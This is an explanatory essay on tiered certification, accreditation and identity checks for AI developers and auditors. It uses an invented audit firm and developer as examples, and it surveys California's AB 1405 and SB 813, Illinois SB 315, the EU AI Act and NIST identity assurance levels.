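# Tiered authentication and accreditation of AI developers and auditors

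## What do certification, accreditation and authentication each establish?

Under a certification regime, an outside body examines an organisation, a person or a product and states whether it meets a written standard. Such regimes already cover radio transmitters, food workers and amusement rides. Researchers and some lawmakers now want one for artificial intelligence. It would apply to developers (the companies that train AI models and offer them to customers) and auditors (the outside specialists who examine those companies' models and safety practices).

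An auditor who examines an unreleased model may see material that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would pay heavily for, so the developer needs to know who the auditor is. The public needs to know that the auditor is competent and has no reason to be lenient. Different bodies establish these facts by different means. A tiered regime sets stricter checks for roles in which an impostor or an incompetent person could do more damage. People use "certified", "accredited", "registered" and "authenticated" almost interchangeably in ordinary speech, which makes such a regime hard to discuss without defining them first.

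### One audit and four questions

Marlpit Assurance is an invented audit firm with thirty employees. Osier, an invented developer, has just finished training a model, and Marlpit wants to examine it before Osier releases it. Marlpit's staff will need accounts on Osier's internal systems for about two months.

Osier first has to find out whether the firm that wrote to it is really Marlpit, a check known as identity proofing. The *Glossary* of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines identity proofing as collecting, validating and verifying information about someone to establish confidence in the identity they claim. For a passport, validation means confirming that the document is authentic and accurate, while verification means confirming that the person presenting it is its true owner. A stolen passport can therefore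 pass validation but should fail verification. The guidelines cover only natural persons. Because Marlpit is a company, Osier would also want an extract from the company register and some proof that the applicant may act on Marlpit's behalf. NIST grades the strength of proofing by identity assurance level.

Proofing comes before anyone issues a credential, which is a checkable record that ties a party to a status. Authentication happens each time the credential is used. Suppose Ruth Amory, an engineer at Marlpit, logs in. In NIST's terms, she has to prove that she possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or hardware key, that was earlier bound to her account. Osier then knows that the person logging in has Amory's authenticator, but it has to infer that the person is Amory and that she still works for Marlpit. If she resigned the day before and Marlpit did not tell Osier,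 the login still works.

None of this shows whether Marlpit knows how to audit an AI model. Osier can learn that from accreditation, in which a higher body examines an auditor and states that it is competent and impartial enough for particular tasks. The restriction to particular tasks is part of the international definition quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Marlpit might be accredited to test a developer's computer security but not to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations share, distinguishes impartiality (objectivity about the result) from independence (freedom from another organisation's control). Even if Osier owns no part of Marlpit and has no say in its management, Marlpit may be inclined to judge it favourably because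 Osier provides a third of its income.

The audit is meant to establish whether Osier meets the standard. If Marlpit concludes that it does and issues a formal statement saying so, that statement is a certification. Carnahan and Phelps separate the steps: auditors gather evidence, someone reviews it and decides, and only then does the certifier issue the statement. The statement must also come from a third party, one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. If Osier's own safety team examined the model and published its conclusions, that would be a first-party declaration. A hospital group that examined the model before buying it would be a second party. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, even an outside consultant counts as first party when working under Osier's control.

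### Registration, designation and licensing

Registration, designation and licensing also describe official standing, and it is easy to mistake them for accreditation or certification.

| Status | Who grants it | Who or what receives it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The keeper of an official list | Anyone who meets the conditions of entry | That the name is on the list |
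| Designation | A public authority | An auditor or certifier | That the body has met published criteria and may do certain official work |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | An auditor or certifier | Competence and impartiality for stated tasks |
| Certification | A third-party certifier | An organisation, person, product or system | That it meets stated requirements |
| Licensing | A public authority | Anyone who wants to carry on a restricted activity | Legal permission, without which the activity is unlawful |

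One body can hold several of these statuses at once. Under the UK government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies*, a body that wants to assess regulated products first passes a competence assessment. The Secretary of State then appoints it, and its name goes into a public database. This database entry is the registration, and it is informative only because the body was assessed and appointed first. Conditions of entry differ between lists. CIO Dive reports that California's new registry of AI auditors comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

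Designation gives a competent body legal authority. PTB, Germany's metrology institute, reproduces the older ISO wording, which defines designation as "governmental authorization" of a body to perform specified assessments. IANZ, New Zealand's accreditation body, explains that under trade agreements the government appoints an authority, which designates assessors that have demonstrated their competence. American agencies do something similar under other names. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, "recognizes" private testing laboratories, requires them to meet two international standards and its own policies, and continues to audit them after recognition.

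A licence grants legal permission. A factory can usually open without a quality certificate, but a doctor who practises without a licence breaks the law. The distinction is less clear where a government forbids the sale of uncertified goods. US rules require certification for radio transmitters, and private firms approved by the Federal Communications Commission issue the certificates, which therefore serve largely as permission to sell.

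Specialists mix the terms as well. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, says some people call the certification of management systems "registration", while NIST uses "registration" for opening a user's account. The UK's Online Safety Act calls software "accredited" if Ofcom, the communications regulator, or someone Ofcom approves has found it accurate enough at detecting terrorist or child-abuse content. In the terms above, this is certification. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a survey of the field that Ofcom commissioned, uses "accreditation" both for checking products and for checking the people who check them.

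Confusing certification with accreditation could sometimes harm a customer. European cooperation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, considered laboratories that obtain certificates under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. It accepted the practice but worried that customers would mistake the certificate for laboratory accreditation, so it told certifiers to word the certificate's scope to prevent that. Marlpit could legally put an ISO 9001 certificate on its letterhead. The certificate would mean that the firm's quality management is in order, but a hurried reader might take it as proof that the firm can audit AI.

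### The chain from accreditor to relying party

These statements depend on one another. ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards institute, describes the chain for ordinary goods. An accreditation body verifies the competence of an assessment body, the assessment body evaluates a product, and the manufacturer delivers the product to a client. In the invented case, the chain runs from an accreditor to Marlpit, then to Osier, and then to a relying party, the term for whoever acts on a credential. The hospital group that buys Osier's model because of the certificate is a relying party. Osier is also a relying party when it opens its systems to Marlpit because Marlpit is accredited.

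The hospital group can check the chain behind the certificate, even though it may be unable to examine the model. European cooperation for Accreditation advises buyers to look for an accreditation mark on the certificate and to confirm that the accreditor has signed the relevant mutual recognition agreement and that the accreditation covers the tests they need. Buyers should also check which standards the tester used, and call the national accreditor if something looks wrong. For AI, coverage would probably matter most, since a firm accredited for one kind of test can easily sell tests that its accreditation doesn't cover.

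Somebody also has to vouch for the accreditor, and the assurance is weaker at this level. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the international standard for their work. This is the same kind of first-party statement that would look weak coming from Osier. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another's competence, supports these declarations. In the European Union, each member state has one non-profit accreditation body appointed by the government. An auditor must normally apply to the body in its own country, which stops auditors from seeking out a lenient accreditor elsewhere. ISO/IEC also accepts less formal sources of an accreditor's authority, including contracts and market acceptance.

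For frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, accreditation of auditors was still only a proposal in January 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) called for an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Their model was the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They say that developers who currently grant deep access mostly do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under such a contract, Osier would have to judge Marlpit's competence itself, despite having an obvious interest in the answer.

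### Keys, signatures and certificates

On a computer network, a credential is often a signed file. The signer has two linked cryptographic keys, a private key that it keeps secret and uses to sign the file, and a public key that it can give to anyone. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the file since. To learn whose public key it is, the reader needs a digital certificate, a file in which a certificate authority ties a name to a public key and signs the result. The reader's software already holds the keys of some authorities, which NIST calls trust anchors. It accepts these keys without anyone higher up vouching for them, just as nobody vouches for the top of the chain of accreditation.

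A digital certificate ties Marlpit's name to a key, whereas the certificate Osier hopes to earn would record that Osier meets a standard. An accreditor could also sign Marlpit's accreditation as a digital record, which Osier's computers could check quickly. A valid signature would prove that the accreditor issued the record, but not that the accreditor had judged Marlpit well.

### When one check passes and another fails

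Suppose Marlpit is who it claims to be. Its company documents are genuine, Amory logs in with her own hardware key, and every signature is valid. But Marlpit's staff are financial accountants who have never tested an AI model. They run a few standard question sets, miss a dangerous capability that a specialist would have looked for, and write a favourable report. The identity checks all worked, but they prove only that the report came from Marlpit, and stronger checks would not have made it any better. Only someone who examined Marlpit's competence could have caught the problem.

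Suppose Marlpit is excellent and deserves its accreditation, and a thief copies the private key from Amory's laptop. The thief's login appears valid to Osier's systems, and Marlpit is still a competent, independent auditor. By NIST's definition, though, a digital certificate indicates that the person it names has sole control of the private key. After the theft this is false, but the certificate does not change. The remedy is revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. For that to work, Marlpit has to notice the theft and tell the issuer, the issuer has to publish the withdrawal, and Osier has to check for it before accepting the login. Until all of this happens, the thief can copy whatever Amory's account can reach.

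Failures can also occur earlier, when the credential is issued. If an impostor persuades the issuer that she represents Marlpit, she receives a genuine credential in Marlpit's name and passes authentication at every login. A login check can be no more reliable than the identity proofing that preceded it. Finally, if every check on the auditor passes but Osier itself fails the audit, the regime has worked as intended.

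### What an auditor gets to see

All this matters more if auditors need non-public information, and Brundage and colleagues argue that they do, because public information is rarely detailed enough for meaningful assurance and developers choose what to disclose. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how computing power is allocated, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is supposed to give.

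The internals include the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, and with enough computing power can run it outside the developer's control and try to train away its refusals of dangerous requests. Security details are also sensitive, because a list of a developer's unfixed weaknesses is close to a set of instructions for breaking in. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks that an audit should examine, and an audit that gives out access carelessly adds to that risk.

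They suggest limiting the exposure by having part of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or by having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. They also point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Those precedents are encouraging, but leaked accounts mostly harm the company and its investors, while a leaked frontier model could harm people who never dealt with Osier. The strength of an identity check should therefore depend on what the auditor will be able to reach, ranging from no check for reading Osier's published safety policy to the strictest check Osier can run for an account that could copy the weights.

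## What do present laws and standards require of AI developers and auditors?

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as experts. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The European Union has its own rules for certifiers, and six American companies have made a voluntary promise at the White House. Companies can also be certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage AI.

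### AB 1405 and the right to sell an audit

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the chaptered (final) text of the bill, which requires California's Government Operations Agency to open the registry on its website by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law.

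California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Marlpit, the invented audit firm, would therefore have to register before examining the controls Osier relies on to meet that duty. It could probably test the same model's knowledge of pathogens without registering, as long as no state legal requirement depended on the result.

To register, an auditor has to give the agency:

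- its business name
- business contact information
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

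The auditor may black out trade secrets in the operating procedure. The agency issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency also publishes the auditor's entry with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. If a change makes the entry materially wrong, the auditor has 90 days to report it.

The independence rules are more detailed. Marlpit could not audit Osier if it had a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. An ordinary audit fee does not count. Marlpit also could not audit controls it had designed or operated for Osier. If Ruth Amory, the Marlpit engineer, had held a responsible job at Osier on the audited systems within the previous twelve months, Marlpit would have to send someone else. She also could not look for a job at Osier while working on the audit.

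The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, prohibited knowing misrepresentation in an audit report, and listed the only circumstances in which an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information. The enacted text contains none of these provisions. Amory could therefore apply for a job at Osier days after finishing a favourable report on it. Osier would also have to protect its secrets mainly by contract, at least until the agency uses its power under the law to adopt further professional standards.

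AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the audited company a written report covering the audit's scope, results and evidence, any deficiencies, and the limits of what the auditor could examine. If Osier refused access to some records and that left a material gap in the evidence, Marlpit would have to disclose the gap. The law doesn't require Marlpit to give the report to anyone but Osier, so a hospital group deciding whether to buy the model has no right under the law to see the report.

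Enforcement starts with a complaint, which any natural person can submit through the registry's website. The agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing anyone, the agency must give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. This protects honest auditors from false complaints by rivals. But because the text doesn't let the agency suspend an auditor immediately, a dishonest auditor can keep working during the process.

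The California Board of Accountancy had warned that the bill could produce inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators. Under the final text, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards satisfy the rules on independence. They also satisfy the rules on report contents if their report covers the required subject matter. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the board.

### SB 813 and the designated expert

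To be designated under SB 813, an auditor has to demonstrate expertise, whereas an auditor can register by supplying information. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) calls designated auditors independent verification organizations. It gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria, but sets no date for the first designation.

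Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and whatever documents the agency needs to verify the application. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. Osier, for example, could not promise Marlpit a bonus for a favorable assessment.

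The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover matters including misrepresentation in an application or audit report, poor documentation and "lapses in cybersecurity". The cybersecurity item is directly relevant to the risk that a thief could use an auditor's account to get into a developer's systems. The corresponding list in the bill's July 2026 version does not include it. AB 1405 has no equivalent for ordinary registered auditors.

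The scheme is voluntary for developers. The text states that no one has to engage one of these organizations, or undergo a covered audit, to develop or deploy AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes a "voluntary flexible framework" and gives 1 January as the law's start date.

An audit might improve a developer's position in court. Suppose a patient sues Osier because its model harmed her, and Osier shows that someone audited the model under a standard identified through SB 813. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the judge or jury may consider it and still find that Osier was careless. Nobody becomes liable solely for failing to follow one of the standards.

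### How a liability shield became a piece of evidence

SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, defeating the claim even if the defendant had been negligent. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

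The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. When a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from either the company or the developer. The staff argued that certified companies would have an incentive not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could help prove intent. They also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

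The proposed supervision of the certifiers was also weak. The Attorney General would have had no power to modify an applicant's plan and would have had to designate at least one organization. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

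Even so, a group of academics and civil-society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. That is a reason to let private experts write and apply standards, but not a reason for a certificate to also take away an injured person's claim. Much of the opposition was to this immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed a good safety standard.

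In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025 and released it in January 2026, after the author had amended it again. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the January rewrite removed the presumption and gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission.

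By the summer of 2026 the bill proposed two tiers of standards. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum compliance standard for meeting the law and an advanced safety standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. The committee added the "relevant to, but not conclusive of" wording in July. Amendments in late August removed both the commission and the two tiers and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed with no votes against.

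Over eighteen months, an audit's legal effect shrank from a nearly complete defence to one item of evidence. Developers therefore have less reason to buy an audit. A lenient auditor can also do less damage, because a court can disregard a bad audit, whereas under the first draft a bad certificate would have blocked the injured person's claim.

### Was California too early?

Industry groups opposed both bills, mostly arguing that a profession of AI auditors did not yet exist. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that the field lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It doubted that these would be ready by 2027, when the bill was then due to take effect. The association also objected to a single state setting standards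 while international bodies were developing them, noting that a joint ISO/IEC committee had already published more than twenty AI standards. It preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system.

The California Chamber of Commerce criticized the commission in SB 813, arguing that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also said the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding in practice, and whether the state's normal rule-making procedure would apply to them. TechNet, another trade association, warned of a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar ones.

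Supporters replied that the lack of regulation was a reason to regulate the field. Assembly staff wrote in a 2025 analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because a 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring software. They added that developers' tests of their own systems followed no common standard either. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, thought a registry would help companies that had never commissioned an audit find a qualified auditor.

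The Assembly committee then quoted the opponents, the Chamber and its allies, who had written that auditors needed to be independent, certified professionals who answered to clear standards and faced consequences for misconduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. California legislators had removed audit mandates from several earlier AI bills, and the committee found no enacted mandate as of July 2026.

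This reply is convincing on professional conduct, because rules on conflicts of interest are a sensible start if nobody regulates auditors, and they do not have to wait for a mature science of AI testing. It is less convincing on technical standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that some systems have none. A registered auditor could then obey the law while using a test that experts would reject.

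The final texts addressed several objections. The registry opens in 2029 instead of 2027, the commission was removed, and SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups and align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The final texts do not resolve TechNet's complaint about a patchwork. The Business Software Alliance and the Chamber were listed as opponents of AB 1405 on 15 August 2026, before the last amendments.

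Cost may become a practical difficulty. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If a hundred auditors registered and their fees covered the full amount, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a thirty-person specialist firm like Marlpit might not be able to. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of administration but does not require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could pay the rest.

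Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more audits being required or expected. Her reading seems the most likely, since a registry of auditors has little use unless somebody needs an audit.

### Illinois, New York and Washington

Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits, its main departure from the California law on which legislators largely modelled it. According to the Assembly committee's summary, written after the Illinois legislature passed the bill, it covers large foundation model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and retain a third party to audit their compliance with the act every year, starting in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill despite the audit requirement.

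The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Its report must list the people involved, describe how the firm handles conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency can read the report, and the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

The summary mentions no register, licence or accreditation for the auditors. They have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the developer picks and pays them. California developers can choose whether to use a registered auditor, while Illinois developers must hire an auditor but can hire one that no public body has examined. Combining the two designs would be an obvious next step, and two members of Congress proposed something close to that in June 2026, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI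 Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license independent verification organizations and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain one of these organizations twice a year.

New York's RAISE Act requires AI developers to register with the state from November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The register identifies the companies the state has to supervise, but registration alone gives no assurance that their models are safe.

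The weakest commitment is an accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as voluntary. No court can enforce it, and a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. The accord could still matter if customers or insurers came to expect the audits.

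### The European Union's notified bodies and external evaluators

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a certifier can become a "notified body", a status close to designation. A member state first assesses the certifier, then reports it to the European Commission and the other member states as fit to examine certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body must have legal personality under national law, be independent of the companies it assesses, and have competent staff and adequate security.

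An applicant can attach a certificate from its national accreditation body. If it has none, it must supply other documents that show it meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it relied on other documents. The Commission then gives the body an identification number and lists it publicly. California will issue a similar number, but an authority must assess a European body before it gets one.

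Under the act, developers of most high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, assess their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. These duties are not yet in force because an amending law has postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

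General-purpose models such as Osier's fall outside the notified-body system. The act puts duties directly on their developers, who can sign a code of practice (2025) to show compliance. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk at issue, experience testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

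The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these conditions. It may go without an evaluator if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while specialists are scarce, but a developer that dislikes scrutiny has little reason to search hard. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it easier to challenge a developer's claim that it found nobody qualified.

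### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it governs its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier then checks whether it does so. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers.

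The certificate covers the organisation within a scope that the organisation proposes. Osier might certify the division that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out the one that trains frontier models. Even a certificate for the whole company would show only that Osier had a working process for identifying dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. The certifier would not necessarily have tested any model for those capabilities. A company can follow its process faithfully and still release a harmful model because its tests were poor or its managers accepted too much risk.

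Certification is voluntary, though customers can require it in contracts. The certificate shows that someone outside the company has examined its procedures, which neither the California registry nor New York's registration shows about a developer.

| Rule | Who falls under it | Subject of the check | Identity check | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | Auditors of AI controls needed under state law | Conduct, after a complaint | Name and contact details; no set strength | Government Operations Agency | On auditors, from 2029 |
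| SB 813, California | Auditors that seek designation | Expertise, methods, independence | Documents to verify the application; no set strength | Government Operations Agency | No duty to apply or to hire one |
| SB 315, Illinois, as passed | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act | Names of audit staff and a signature; no set strength | Auditor that the developer retains | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
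| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Registration details | No set strength reported | New York State | Yes |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Certifiers of some high-risk systems | Competence, independence, security | Legal personality; no set strength | National authority | Yes |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers that sign | Systemic risks of a model | No set strength for evaluators | Developer chooses the evaluator | Voluntary to sign |
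| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls | None reported | External auditor | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that applies | AI management system | No set strength | Accredited or other certifier | No |

### Does AB 1405 check who the auditor is?

AB 1405 requires identifying details but does not require the agency to verify them. The agency does not have to consult a company register, examine anyone's identity document or confirm that the person filling in the form is authorized to act for the firm. In NIST's terms, the law provides for collecting information but not for validating or verifying it. It sets no identity assurance level and gives the agency no grounds for rejecting a doubtful applicant.

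The requirements became looser as the bill advanced. The amendments Assembly staff described in 2025 called for an email address, a telephone number that reached a person, and a physical address and website if the auditor had them. Auditors who claimed a certification or accreditation also had to name the body that granted it, which staff said would help ensure the credentials were legitimate. The enacted text requires only "business contact information" and the credentials themselves, so a firm can list an accreditation without naming the accreditor, which makes the claim harder to check.

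Suppose an impostor registers as Marlpit Assurance, giving her own telephone number and email address, a description copied from the firm's website and a plausible operating procedure. The agency issues a number and publishes her entry. When she approaches Osier, an employee looks up the number, finds the right company name and rings the published telephone number to confirm, and the impostor answers. The official entry has made the fraud more convincing than a cold email would have been. The real Marlpit could complain once it found out, but by then the impostor might have had access to Osier's systems for weeks.

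Legislators have reasons to leave the details out of a statute. Identity technology changes, they are poorly placed to choose an assurance level, and the agency has more than two years to adopt regulations before the registry opens. The agency's general power to make "reasonably necessary" regulations may well extend to identity checks. The registry also doesn't give anyone access to a model. Osier grants that access and can require stronger proof of identity first.

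SB 813 offers somewhat better protection because applicants for designation must supply the documents the agency needs to verify their applications. The agency could use that provision to demand proof of identity as well as skill. It has until January 2028 to write the application requirements, which will determine whether it does so and how strict the proof must be.

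## How strong should the identity check be at each tier?

California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors who apply for designation must prove who they are. It could adopt the levels in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), which set three levels each for identity proofing and authentication and base the choice of level on the harm an impostor could do. US federal agencies must follow this method for their online services, and anyone else may adopt it.

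### What each identity assurance level demands

NIST classifies identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card with a photograph is usually fair evidence, and a driving licence is usually strong. A passport with a chip can be superior, because a computer can check the issuing government's digital signature on the chip's data.

Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, an applicant at level 1 presents one piece of evidence of any class. The proofing service confirms that the evidence is genuine and checks her core details, including a government identifier, against an authoritative or credible source. She then must show that the evidence is hers, for example by returning a code sent to an address associated with it. All this can happen online without anyone from the service taking part. The aim is to stop attacks that scale, such as software that opens thousands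 of accounts with stolen data.

Level 2 requires either one superior piece of evidence or two pieces, at least one of them strong. The applicant can show that the documents are hers through an automated face comparison, by unlocking a digital credential such as a phone-based driving licence, or through a manual check. For the manual check, a trained agent compares her face with the photograph, or the service posts a code to her physical address. NIST accepts posted codes because they slow down mass attacks, but warns that a relative or someone who redirects the mail could intercept one.

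Level 3 requires the same documents as level 2, but a trained agent must attend the session, either in the same room or by video link to a kiosk that the proofing service controls. The service also takes and keeps a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint. Suppose Ruth Amory, the Marlpit engineer, passes the check on Monday and collects her login key on Thursday. The service must compare her with Monday's sample before handing over the key, so that nobody else can collect it in her name.

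### What each authenticator assurance level demands

The authenticator assurance levels, which the 2025 edition renames "authentication assurance levels", grade logins after the identity check. They are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels, which are proposed grades for how far readers can rely on an audit.

| NIST requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof at login | One factor, such as a password | Two factors | Two factors, including a key that cannot leave its hardware |
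| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle period | No set limit | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A fake login page can collect Amory's password and the six-digit code from her phone, and the attacker can type both into the real site within seconds. A phishing-resistant key ties its response to the address of the genuine site, so a response collected by a fake page won't work on the real one. The level 3 hardware rule would have stopped the thief who copied the private key from Amory's laptop. It also excludes passkeys that sync between devices through a cloud account.

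NIST says the levels guard against stolen credentials but not against a user who willingly shares her own, which few technical controls can detect. If Amory lends her key and its PIN to a colleague who never went through proofing, the login looks normal to Osier.

### Why NIST grades the two separately

An earlier edition of the US government's guidelines, reproduced by OpenID Foundation Japan (2019), used a single scale of four levels that rose with the consequences of an authentication error. NIST then split the scale into separate components, because a service can need a high level of one and a low level of another.

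Suppose an Osier employee wants to tell Marlpit about a safety problem without giving his name. Marlpit needs a strong login to confirm that each message comes from the same person and to keep everyone else out of the correspondence, but asking for his passport would probably end the conversation. NIST allows a pseudonym at every authenticator level. If a single scale set both identity proofing and login strength, Marlpit would have to collect the employee's passport to give him a good login, and would then hold a document that could expose him. Conversely, an outside expert who reads one document once in a locked room may need strict proofing but no account.

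Separate grades also show when a strong login method is paired with a weak identity check. If Osier issues strong hardware keys after checking only an email address, an impostor who passes that check will have a very secure account.

### From the harm to the level

In NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the choice of level takes five steps:

1. Describe the service, its groups of users and everyone whom a failure could affect.
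2. For each group, rate the harm an intruder could do with that group's permissions as low, moderate or high.
3. Convert the rating into starting levels.
4. Adjust those levels for privacy, ease of use and current threats, and record the reasons.
5. Measure how the checks perform, and revise them.

Low harm leads to level 1, moderate harm to level 2 and high harm to level 3, for both identity proofing and authentication. The organisation can then adjust either level. A service that needs no personal information can skip proofing.

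The second step takes the most work. NIST gives the example of an online system that controls a water-treatment plant. Technicians, auditors and system administrators all log in with different permissions, so the operator has to rate each group separately. It also has to count harm to the people who drink the water, though they never use the system. Osier would likewise have to count the harm a thief could do to other people with its model, as well as its own commercial losses.

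NIST also describes typical users at each level. Access to proprietary information suggests identity assurance level 2. Administrator access to servers or security data, or to very large sets of sensitive data, suggests level 3. An organisation has to document any change it makes to the starting levels, including changes to save money.

### How the European levels differ

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 grades electronic identity schemes as low, substantial or high. It defines these levels by their results. A low scheme reduces the risk that someone misuses or alters an identity, a substantial one reduces it substantially, and a high one is meant to prevent it. An implementing regulation of 2015 adds requirements for enrolment, managing the credential and logging in. A scheme earns a level only if it meets that level's requirements in all of these areas, so one grade covers both proofing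 and authentication.

The single grade suits the regulation's purpose of making national schemes usable across borders. A public service that requires a substantial or high login must accept another member state's scheme at the same level or above, once that state has notified it to the Commission. Officials in Portugal can therefore accept an Estonian identity card without studying how Estonia issues it. But a single grade is less flexible, and no level on the European scale naturally fits the anonymous Osier employee, who needs a strong login and no proofing.

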